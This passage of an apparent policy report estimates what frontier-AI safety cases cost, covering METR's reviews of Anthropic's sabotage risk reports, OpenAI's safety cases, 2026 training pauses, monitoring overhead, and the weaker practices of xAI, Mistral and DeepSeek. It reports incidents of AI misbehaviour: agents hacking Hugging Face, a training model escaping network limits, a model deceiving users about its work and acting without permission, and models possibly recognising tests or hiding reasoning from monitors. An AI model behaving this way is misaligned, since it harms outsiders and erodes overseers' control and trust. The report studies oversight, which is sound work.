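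One of the five questions led Anthropic to find a mistake. Anthropic had first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones.

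Bowman and colleagues say the review also led them to revise their threat models substantially and supported changes in how Anthropic trains its models. In the North Sea, by comparison, HSE found that only about a tenth of its formal notes produced a tangible safety improvement. A single report cannot establish a rate, but it suggests that review can expose real gaps even at a company with mature risk management, and the company then has to pay to close them.

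Anthropic has since made such reports a regular practice. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed versions of the sabotage risk report dated 11 February and 3 March 2026, and published both reviews on 12 March. In the second, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR still identified places where more analysis would help. Under version 3 of its policy, Anthropic also writes broader Risk Reports. METR (2026) reviewed one section of the first, on the danger of models automating research and development, and published the review in May. METR again updated its review after Anthropic proposed changes. A budget for one round of review per document would therefore be too small.

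Finding reviewers may be the bigger constraint. While METR was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, it was also assessing how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI agents internally, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In Victoria, regulators and chemical companies competed for the same few specialists, and a law requiring outside review of every frontier model would probably create similar competition for the services of METR and the few organisations like it.

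### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI does use the term "safety case", but for a decision made earlier in a model's life. On 29 September 2026 it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a company should submit a structured safety case before a frontier run of this kind. Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, should review it, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge would be accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews.

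Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says the company now writes explicit safety cases before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to increase capability significantly, NDTV Profit reports. How much work this takes depends on how strict the cases are. In the September guidelines, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines do not cover deployment. OpenAI does not appear to have published a completed case, so outsiders can't tell how long one is or how many people wrote it.

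The best staffing figure is for the outside reviewers. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, whose first assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That is two staff-years, or $1 million at $500,000 per staff-year. If the other three teams were the same size, all four would cost $4 million, not counting their computing or the time OpenAI researchers spend answering their questions.

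Apollo's team will examine four claims that a safety case would have to support, including that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers and that monitors would detect any reasoning about doing so. According to the same newsletter, the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees, and this criticism has some merit. Fuller access would presumably add to the expense, mostly by taking more of OpenAI's staff time.

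OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that the new requirements for safety cases and for stronger evidence that models act as their developers intend "slow the pace of model releases". It did not say by how many days, or how much of the delay came from the safety cases.

### The pauses of 2026

Most of what Anthropic and OpenAI lost by holding back models in 2026 was not a cost of safety cases.

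In July, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing, might reach the level of hacking ability that its safety framework calls Critical. In response to these two developments, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It was still holding back its largest planned run when it published this account on 18 August. It also rebuilt the isolated environments in which it trains and tests models, and wrote that this had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

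A second stop followed in September. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got past its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

The two-week pause and the 11-day stop were responses to incidents, and a company that finds its agents attacking outsiders would have to stop whether or not a law required a safety case. OpenAI said it was using the hold on the largest run to test its safeguards and establish more evidence of alignment before going ahead, which a safety case before training would also require. Part of that delay may therefore indicate the delay a requirement would cause, but the incident and the new standard arrived together, as Piper Alpha and the Cullen Report did, and OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the delay each caused.

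OpenAI also cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to press reports recounted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model deceived users in tests about what it had done more often than its predecessor did, and it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Altman described the cancellation as a normal product decision, since users would not have liked the model. If so, the loss belongs in the baseline. The loss was also less than the full cost of the model, because OpenAI hopes to train later versions from the same base.

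Anthropic's delay comes closest to one caused by a standard. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start the first stage of training its next model at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. He attributed the delay to a wish "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" rather than to a specific incident, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Even so, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to ruin the company, but one day's share price, less than two weeks after the shares were listed, can't show what the delay cost.

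No law made Anthropic wait, so a strict accounting would include the six weeks in the baseline too. But in the same essay, Amodei called for a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. As in the North Sea, a study that counted costs only from the date of such a law would miss whatever Anthropic and OpenAI had done in anticipation of it.

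### Monitoring and staff

OpenAI has published one figure for the cost of a safeguard. Its new monitoring system inspects a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing used to run the models it monitors, though the share varies widely between workloads. At that rate, a developer that spent $500 million a year on computing to run monitored models would pay about $100 million more for the monitoring.

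Much like an oil company's shut-off valves, monitoring is a physical measure that costs money and that a safety case can cite as evidence. OpenAI extended its monitoring because of the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities. But if a developer without such a system had to argue that its training runs were under control, it would probably have to build one, and the expense would be a gap-closing cost of the requirement. OpenAI also built a system that can stop its research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of a command, but it has not published what that system cost.

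Anthropic's most visible staff expense was moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. At $500,000 each, they cost $75 million a year, but Anthropic was already paying them. It gave up the product work they would otherwise have done, which could be worth more or less than their salaries. Only some of the new work would support a safety case. Better security helps show that nobody can steal a dangerous model, but Anthropic would have to keep its service running for customers anyway. Counting all 150 engineers would therefore overstate the cost of safety cases, the same mistake the offshore company made when it included unrelated work in its answer to HSE.

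### An example in which delay outweighs paperwork

Neither company has published the amounts, so the cost of delaying a release and the cost of writing the documentation can only be compared using invented figures. Suppose a developer with $52 billion in yearly revenue, or $1 billion a week, expects a new model to add 5%, or $50 million a week. Its documentation takes 20 staff-years at $500,000 each, a total of $10 million. If the safety case delays the release by two weeks, the developer forgoes $100 million in revenue, ten times the cost of the documentation. At this rate, a delay costs more than the documentation after a day and a half.

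The example assumes that the developer loses the revenue for good. This is right if the next model will replace this one on a fixed date, since a late start then shortens its time on sale. If the next model slips by two weeks as well, the developer earns the same money later and loses only the interest. The table gives both results for a model that would sell for a year, using the British Treasury's rate of 3.5%:

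| Delay | All the extra revenue lost | Half lost, half postponed | All postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | $100 million | $52 million | $3.5 million |
| Six weeks | $300 million | $155 million | $10.5 million |

If a two-week delay only postpones the income, its cost depends on the discount rate. At 3.5%, a rate used by government, the delay costs less than the $10 million of documentation. At 15%, which may be closer to what investors in an AI company expect, it costs $15 million, and delay is again the larger cost.

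Revenue also overstates the loss, because running a model for customers takes a lot of computing. If paying for that computing takes up 40% of the extra revenue, the two-week delay loses the company $60 million, which is still the largest cost.

The cost depends much more on whether the safety case delays the model's release than on how long the document is. A developer that writes the case during training and gets it reviewed before the model is ready might lose no time. METR's first review of Anthropic's work took 67 days, but Opus 4 was already on sale, so the review delayed nothing. If a law had made Anthropic wait those 67 days, it would have forgone about $480 million. Legislators could therefore reduce the cost more by choosing when the review must end than by requiring a shorter document.

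A rule for everyone might also disadvantage each developer less than the voluntary pauses did. OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI argues that shared standards would remove the disadvantage for companies that take more care. This is plausible among the companies a law covers, because customers cannot switch to a rival's new model if its release is also delayed. It would not help against developers the law doesn't cover, and OpenAI, as one of the leaders, stands to gain from a rule that also slows its competitors.

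Altman nevertheless wrote that slowing down when necessary would be "well worth this cost", though he did not try to calculate it. Neither company has shown that its delays reduced risk by a particular amount.

### What a stricter standard would add

All these figures are for the kind of safety case developers write now. A high-assurance safety case, which would justify great confidence that a model will not cause a catastrophe, needs much stronger evidence and can cost far more.

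A developer that has to show with 95% confidence that its model does something dangerous in fewer than one task in a million needs about three million tests with no failures. At $1 a test, that evidence would cost $3 million. For one task in a billion, it would need about three billion tests, at a cost of $3 billion.

Even that assumes a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. METR doubted this in its review of the pilot report, because it thought Opus 4 might have learned to recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Good results would then be weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed, however many times it ran the tests. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. Anthropic had argued that the model often made clear errors on tasks that took it more than tens of minutes, which a developer couldn't argue about a model that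 works reliably for days.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if extremely capable AI arrives within about four years. In particular, he thinks it would take too long to build security strong enough to keep the most capable governments from stealing a model, and to gather good evidence that the model is not scheming (pretending to cooperate while secretly pursuing other goals). He doubts that a company without this security and evidence would slow down voluntarily, or that a government would act quickly enough to force it to.

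The events of 2026 are weak evidence against Greenblatt's prediction about slowing down. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training, and Anthropic did so without an incident forcing it to. But they waited for weeks, while the evidence Greenblatt has in mind might take years to gather. Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress on safety did not satisfy him by January, but he also called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. These events are still compatible with Greenblatt's prediction that companies would go ahead without high assurance.

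Specialists from older industries complain instead that AI developers are leaving out much of the method they borrowed. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare published sketches of AI safety cases with established practice. They find that most of the sketches justify a finished model by pointing out that it did nothing dangerous in tests. They reply that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that tests are only one step in the argument. They warn that a case written at the end can become "paper safety", an exercise that confirms what everyone already believed, and the Nimrod's safety case was such an exercise.

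Their alternative would start before training, with a list of hazards and a record of what the developer did about each one. To limit a model's knowledge of biological weapons, for example, a developer might filter its training data, then train it to refuse dangerous requests, and then document the remaining risk and who accepted it. This would require more documentation over a longer period, but it could save money overall because filtering data before training costs much less than retraining the model later.

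OpenAI's safety cases partly avoid this criticism because they come before a reinforcement learning run. But Feakins and colleagues also object to making a separate case for each stage, since a decision at one stage affects the risk at the next. OpenAI's September guidelines cover only one stage. By November, it required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use and another before release, which is somewhat closer to a continuous argument.

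Part of the extra cost comes from a lack of standards. Carmakers can take their safety requirements from an international standard, ISO 26262, but Feakins and colleagues note that frontier AI has no equivalent. Each developer therefore has to decide which hazards count and how much evidence is enough, and defend those choices. The first companies to write strict safety cases would pay to work this out, and later ones could copy their approach.

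Feakins and colleagues are less convincing on how to limit the expense. They observe that if a model has even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the severity in a risk assessment seems to be infinite, and they suggest that the ALARP principle eases the problem. But if the harm is infinite, no cost is grossly disproportionate to it, so a company could never use ALARP to justify an end to its spending. A regulator would first have to put a finite value on the harm.

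They also mention work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A developer could reasonably cite this large improvement in an ordinary safety case, but it is still far from the one-in-a-million standard in the example. Nobody knows whether the same technique could meet that standard, or how much meeting it would cost.

Where the evidence doesn't exist yet, the developer has to pay for research with no known end date or withhold the model. Suppose the research costs $200 million a year and has a one-in-three chance of succeeding in any year. It would take three years on average, at a cost of $600 million for the research and, for the developer in the earlier example, $7.8 billion in forgone revenue. There is a 30% chance that the research still won't have succeeded after three years.

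The developer could also restrict the release, for example by offering the model only to selected customers or without internet access, and argue only that it is safe under those conditions. The developer would give up some revenue, but the evidence it needs would be easier to get.

Weaker safety cases may be worth writing even if high assurance is out of reach. Joshua Clymer, another AI safety researcher, expects them to be valuable mostly because they help the people writing them think more clearly. Anthropic's pilot gives this view some support, since METR's questions about the draft led the company to correct a mistake about its own training. That would make the pilot good value even if it cost a few million dollars.

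Greenblatt thinks less demanding cases have some good effects, but fairly small ones, especially at less responsible companies. He also worries that asking researchers to argue that a model is safe encourages them to believe it, a worry Leveson had about older industries. He would rather they collected evidence of danger that outsiders can understand. Feakins and colleagues answer that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and they blame the way AI developers have used the method. Anthropic's risk reports are a reasonable compromise, because the people writing them can describe the risk without having to conclude that it is acceptable. METR also published its remaining objections alongside the pilot report, so readers could see where the argument was weak. A regulator that accepted less demanding cases could require such objections to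 be published, at very little extra cost.

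## Developers with less mature risk management: xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek

Anthropic and OpenAI had much of the evidence for a safety case before they began to write one. xAI (Elon Musk's company, which makes the Grok models), Mistral (the leading French developer) and DeepSeek (a Chinese developer) have published far less. In July 2026 they were the only three of nine companies to fail an independent rating of AI safety practices. They would probably have to spend much more on closing gaps in their risk management than on writing a safety case, so making the document cheaper to write would reduce their burden only slightly.

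### What the ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers 37 indicators in six domains, from dangerous-capability tests to whistleblower protection. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, collected public documents and survey answers until 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in each domain, each deciding how much weight to give the individual indicators. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them.

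A narrower rating from SaferAI, another non-profit, covers only the text of the frameworks that twelve companies had published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the framework states the maximum risk the company will accept from each kind of danger. On each criterion, a framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may".

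| Developer | Index score, 2026 (0 to 4.3) | Index grade for risk assessment | Index grade for safety framework | SaferAI framework score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | 20% |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No framework |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No framework |

Both ratings depend on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice and cannot verify companies' claims. The three leaders answered its survey, while xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek did not, and answering is one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which is a policy position rather than a risk management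 practice.

SaferAI's method has the opposite weakness, because a company can score well on promises it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. They also check only whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works. SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest.

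The two ratings differ on how far behind xAI is. In the rating based only on companies' promises, xAI matches Google DeepMind at identifying risks (22% each) and analysing them (21% each), and scores slightly higher on governance. Nearly all of its deficit is in risk treatment, the measures that would reduce a risk, where it scores 5% and Google DeepMind 27%. But the institute's experts gave xAI an F for governance and Google DeepMind a C-. The institute's rating is probably the better guide to the cost of a safety case, because it covers which tests a company has run as well as what it has promised.

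xAI and DeepSeek also seem to be getting worse. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, xAI scored 1.17 and DeepSeek 1.02, while Anthropic's score was almost the same as in 2026. Part of the fall may come from changes in the rating. The institute added indicators for safety incidents and military use, and xAI had answered the survey for earlier editions.

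Even the leaders are mature only by the standards of this industry. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied its competitors' best provision on every criterion would still score only 51%, so a regulator that required what they expect would find gaps at Anthropic too. The leaders have also weakened their promises to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it.

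### What the three companies would have to build

The table shows where the three developers stood in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Any of them may have published more since.

| | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Yes | No | No |
| Model assessed | Grok 4.1 | V4 | Mistral Large 3 |
| Biological and chemical tests | Yes | None reported | None reported |
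| Hacking tests | Yes | None reported | None reported |
| Published audit or oversight arrangements | None | None | None |
| Published whistleblower policy | No | No | No |

xAI has the most to build on. In October 2024 SaferAI gave it zero out of five, according to Chow (2024), in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*. xAI has since produced a framework, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists among twelve that developers have published. For Grok 4.1, it tested knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry, the ability to correct faulty laboratory protocols, and hacking.

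These tests could support part of an inability argument, because xAI reported that Grok 4.1 was well below human experts at hacking. An inability argument about biology looks less promising. Meta could not make one for its 2026 model Muse Spark, because it concluded that it could not rule out the model contributing substantially to a chemical or biological attack without added safeguards. If xAI's current model is as capable as Muse Spark, xAI would have to show that its safeguards work, and risk treatment is the weakest part of its framework.

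The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also found that xAI had published no data on how well Grok could do AI research. They criticised xAI for weak elicitation, the work testers do to bring out a model's full capabilities. Weak elicitation seriously undermines an inability argument because a model may fail a test only because testers didn't try hard enough. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure in the framework that connects a crossed threshold to a release decision. Giving someone the authority to stop a release costs almost nothing unless they use it, but recruiting a team that can test models properly is expensive and slow.

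A reviewer would also have reason to question xAI closely. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 omitted them, and Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded the draft thresholds. The institute's reviewers gave xAI a failing grade on current harms, citing reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images, including images of minors. They credited Z.ai, a Chinese competitor, with some useful incident response procedures, but listed no progress for xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral.

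Mistral promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to publish a framework. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed it among the signatories that had not. Mistral may have documents that outsiders cannot see, since companies that follow the EU's code send their frameworks to the AI Office. But without test results, it has no public basis for even an inability argument about Mistral Large 3.

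DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, and the institute warns against judging Chinese companies only by Western disclosure practices. Chinese law requires generative AI providers to register their algorithms and assess security before release, so DeepSeek should have some experience of writing for a regulator. However, no binding national rule covers catastrophic risks from frontier models. China's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 recommends regular tests, including for loss of control. DeepSeek may therefore need less help with documents than its F grade suggests, but it may still lack the evidence that a safety case would contain.

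The headings in METR's framework document (2025) show how much a company without a framework has to set up, including qualified evaluation teams, enough resources for testing, monitoring after release, outside evaluators, reports on each model and on internal use, and readiness for serious incidents. Most of these require staff, so they are harder to carry out than to write down.

The gap could be smaller than it looks for a developer whose models are behind the frontier. When the institute chose its companies in April 2026, DeepSeek did not have a model in the top ten for capability. A weak model may fail the standard tests for dangerous skills by a wide margin, so its developer could make an inability argument without building elaborate safeguards. The developer would need a much more expensive argument once its models caught up.

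### When anyone can download the model

DeepSeek and Mistral publish the weights of many of their models, which limits the safety arguments they can use. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and train it further. The developer cannot monitor how people use those copies, close an abuser's account, add safeguards later or take the model back.

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues depends on such powers, because its hypothetical developer hosts the model itself. That developer's margin for later improvements includes extra training with about a tenth of the computing originally used. An open-weight developer could also write a new case once improvements exceeded its margin, but it could do little if the model had become dangerous. Its margin therefore has to cover whatever people might do to the model for as long as they keep copies. For a model that took 10^26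 operations to train, a tenth is 10^25, which few outsiders can afford today, though more will be able to as computing gets cheaper.

The developer can argue that the model lacks dangerous capabilities even after determined people have modified it. To support this, its testers have to remove the model's refusals, train it on dangerous material and connect it to tools, as an attacker would, and then measure what it can do. Developers of closed models already do some of this. Anthropic, for example, tests versions of its models that it has not trained to refuse harmful requests. But an open-weight developer has to go further, because it cannot recall the released weights if its testers miss something.

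If the model does have dangerous capabilities, the developer needs safeguards that survive modification. Training the model to refuse is a poor safeguard because users can train it to stop refusing. People who run the weights on their own machines can also leave out a separate filter. One such filter is Shieldstral, a small model Mistral released in August 2026 that checks text and images against a written policy, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026). Shieldstral could still strengthen a safety case for a service that Mistral runs itself.

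Removing dangerous material from the training data seems more promising, because a user would then have to find the missing knowledge and teach it to the model. A well-equipped group might manage that, so the developer would have to test how much effort it takes. A reviewer would also need to know what was in the data. Mistral's stated policy is not to discuss its training data, and Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives the company a zero for disclosing how it acquires the data. Mistral could show the data to a reviewer in confidence, as Anthropic did with unredacted drafts.

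An open-weight developer might also argue that its model adds little danger because people can already download similar ones. This can be true, but it is a risky basis for a safety case because if each developer compares its model with the last one released, the standard can fall a little with each release. Stelling and colleagues similarly criticize frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors.

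Publishing the weights saves some money, because outside reviewers can test the model without special access and the developer no longer has to protect the weights from theft. But a developer that cannot make either argument has to keep the weights private, and may lose customers who wanted to run the model themselves. It could compromise by offering the model through its own service for a few months and publishing the weights only if it finds nothing alarming while monitoring use. This delays the release, and people who behave well while monitored may still misuse the model once the weights are public.

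### Two firms with the same documentation cost

Nobody has published an estimate of what a safety case would cost xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek, and their risk management ratings cannot be converted into euros. A hypothetical example can show how much a developer's skill at risk management and its size each contribute to the cost.

Two firms each spend €1 million on documentation. The firm with mature risk management has no gap to close, so its total cost is 0.05% of its €2 billion investment. The firm with less mature risk management also has to spend €20 million on closing its gap. Its total of €21 million is 8.4% of its €250 million investment, 168 times the mature firm's percentage.

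This comparison changes two things at once, so the table adds a small firm with no gap and a large firm with one:

| Burden as a share of investment | Invests €2 billion | Invests €250 million |
|---|---|---|
| No gap | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| €20 million gap | 1.05% | 8.4% |

The gap multiplies the burden by 21 at either size, and investing an eighth as much multiplies it by eight with or without a gap. Together, these give the factor of 168.

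If documentation cost half as much, each firm would save €500,000. The mature firm's burden would fall by half, to 0.025%, but the less mature firm's would fall only from 8.4% to 8.2%. Halving the cost of closing the gap instead would reduce the less mature firm's burden to 4.4%.

The example leaves out the costs of review and delay, which would probably widen the difference, since weaker operators in Victoria often had longer reviews. But it also overstates the difference by charging the less mature firm's entire extra cost to one investment. If that firm could reuse everything it had built across five models of the same size, it would pay €25 million on a total investment of €1.25 billion, or 2%. Its true burden would be between 2% and 8.4%, because it could reuse its test software but would have to keep paying its testers.

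As with Developers A and B, both firms may spend the same amount, here €21 million, if the mature one was already doing the work voluntarily. The less mature firm then loses a cost advantage, and because it is smaller, €21 million is a much larger part of its budget.

### Do such rules protect the leaders?

A familiar objection to AI regulation is that the leading companies can afford it but their challengers cannot. ITIF raised a version of it in its warning about open-source projects and the Commerce Department's survey. The objection gained force in September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were campaigning for binding federal rules. Critics pointed out that the largest developers could easily absorb the cost of lawyers, auditors and compliance staff. This can be a problem even if the leaders are acting in good faith, because a company naturally thinks its own practices are sensible, and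 a law that copies them will cost that company least.

Mistral and DeepSeek could host outside evaluators before releasing a model, because both are companies whose managers decide when to publish. Some critics say open-weight developers could not do this because they have no central organisation, which may be true of a volunteer project.

One reply, which Buhl and colleagues would probably share, is that the less mature firm was already obliged to spend the €20 million and was saving money at the public's expense. This is a good answer to a complaint about fairness, but it doesn't show that competition will survive, because a justified cost can still drive a firm out of the market. The reply also applies only to spending that makes a model safer. If €5 million of the €20 million went on tests that produced no useful information, the firm was never obliged to spend that part.

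Another reply is that the laws mostly exempt small firms. The exemption works fairly well in California, which uses a revenue threshold, but less well in Europe, where the duties depend mainly on training compute. The Future Society estimates that a model at the EU's threshold takes an investment of about €235 million, so the less mature firm in the example could well be just large enough to face the full duties. The barrier is most likely to matter for firms of about this size.

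The ratings also suggest that a lack of money doesn't fully explain weak risk management. xAI has raised billions of dollars from investors, so it could presumably have paid for a safety team. Microsoft and Amazon are much richer than G42 but score lower in SaferAI's rating, at 18% each, though G42 had SaferAI's help. But the three companies with the lowest scores, Magic, Naver and Cohere, are not among the largest in the industry, so the ratings don't rule out an effect of size.

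To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare small firms that manage risk well with large firms that don't. If the burden comes mainly from being small, the small firms will struggle and large ones like xAI will comply easily. If it comes mainly from poor risk management, the small firms will cope and the large ones will have to spend heavily or delay their models. The example gives a burden of 0.4% for the small firms and 1.05% for the large ones, but only because it assumes a gap of €20 million. With a gap of €5 million, the large firms' burden would be 0.3%, lower than that of the small firms.

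Researchers should also count firms that leave a market, stop growing just below a threshold or never start, and they would need to investigate each exit. When the salvage company in Victoria stopped recovering arsenic, the state lost a business but was also rid of a hazard. The same might be true when a developer withdraws a model it cannot show to be safe. But if firms with harmless models also withdraw them, the critics are right that the rule is shutting out useful competition.

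Whether developers should already have spent the gap-closing money depends on what it achieves. Independent testers could attack a firm's models before and after it spends the €20 million to see whether dangerous requests succeed less often. They would have to modify open-weight models first, as a determined user would. Regulators would also need to know what developers were spending before a rule applied to them, and the best time to ask xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek is before they start preparing for it.

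## Proposals to lower the cost: templates, automation and delayed commencement

Researchers have proposed three ways to make a safety case requirement cheaper. Developers could fill in a shared template, or use software and AI models to run tests and to write and update the case. Legislators could also delay the requirement until AI can do most of the work cheaply. Templates and drafting tools mainly reduce documentation cost, which is a small part of the total cost for a developer with weak risk management. Automated testing could save such a developer more, but nobody appears to have measured how much more.

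### Templates

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument about hacking. A developer starts from the claim that deploying its system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then breaks this into narrower claims until test results can support each one.

The developer first fills in a list of risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a person without technical skills who uses the model to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses proxy tasks, exercises that should predict real-world ability, such as breaking into a test system to find a hidden string of characters. It sets a threshold for each group of tasks, ideally by measuring how well novices and trained beginners do without the model. Finally, it decides whether the model will work alone or with a person, and enters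 the results.

Much of a safety case could probably carry over to the next model, including the order of the claims, the reasons for choosing the tasks, and the procedures for revising the case or taking the model offline in an emergency. The test results could not, so for each new model the developer has to run the tasks again and show that its testers brought out the model's full ability with better prompts, extra tools and further training.

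Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer a wider set of templates. Developers keep a template's structure and replace the specific claims and evidence. They tried one on an AI system that replaces one of the two people who score bids for government contracts. Even for this modest system, both human-only and human-AI pairs had to assess 200 synthetic bids. Inconsistency averaged 2.8% for the human-AI pairs and 3.0% for the human-only pairs.

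A completed template can still be a weak argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of the hacking template with seven components. If all seven must hold and the doubts about them are independent, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993^7 is about 0.95. With only 95% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion falls to about 70%. Raising confidence in the components takes better evidence, and a template doesn't reduce the cost of producing it.

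Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks at which the model does badly. A regulator could prevent this by prescribing the tasks, but a mistake in the prescribed template would then appear in every developer's safety case.

The hacking template is also least useful to the leading developers, who can probably no longer make an inability argument about their models' hacking. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) works through the argument they would need next, but warns that new jailbreaks and changing threats will keep forcing developers to revise it.

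### Dynamic safety cases

Engineers continually update a dynamic safety case with data from the system in use. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits the idea to Denney, Pai and Habli. It adds that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires "safety performance indicators". Each indicator links a measurement to a claim in the safety case, and the claim has failed if the measurement goes beyond its threshold.

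Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, show how this could work for software that recognises traffic cones at roadworks. In tests, the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106. They turn these counts into a degree of belief that the software works:

belief = found ÷ (found + missed + 2)

This gives 0.956. Disbelief, calculated in the same way from the missed cones, is 0.043, and the remainder is uncertainty. The 2 represents initial ignorance and matters less as evidence accumulates. Once the car is driving, a monitor records a violation whenever the software misses too large a share of nearby cones. Confidence in the claim rises gradually without violations and drops immediately when one occurs.

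Herd and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator, where the position of every cone is known. An AI developer has no complete list of the harmful requests it receives. It can count the requests its monitor catches but not those the monitor misses, so a poor monitor could make the safety case look stronger.

Lee and colleagues describe a similar proposal for frontier AI, in which Cârlan and colleagues linked claims about hacking to live measurements. Such a system would save staff from rereading a long document to find the passages that a new result affects, but they would still have to investigate each warning, repair the safeguard and collect new evidence. Total spending could rise, because a developer that gets a warning every week has more to investigate than one that reviews its case once a year.

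Marino and Lane want to automate the repair as well. In their design, a program called the Inspector looks for breaches of AI law and another, the Mechanic, fixes them, for instance by filtering a dataset or retraining a model, until the Inspector finds none. They have published design goals for these programs, but not a working system. Automatic repair would complicate a safety case, because some of the evidence gathered before a model was retrained may not apply to the new version.

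### AI models as authors

Companies that sell AI tools for safety analysis claim that the tools reduce certification effort by 60% to 80%, according to *The Competence Shadow* (2026), but there appears to be no published measurement of the time AI saves on a complete safety case.

The closest figure comes from *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025), which reports that people using an AI tool took 63% less time to correct each error in a set of rules for how a machine should behave. The study was preliminary and had two small groups. Each group worked both with and without the tool, so practice may explain part of the time saved. Correcting conflicting rules is also a much narrower job than arguing that a frontier model is safe.

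There is also little evidence on quality. *The Competence Shadow* cites a study by Diemert and Weber in which 64% of AI-generated responses in a hazard analysis contained useful information. *SAFARI* (2026), which tests several leading models on real industrial hazard analyses, describes earlier work on such tools as mostly case studies.

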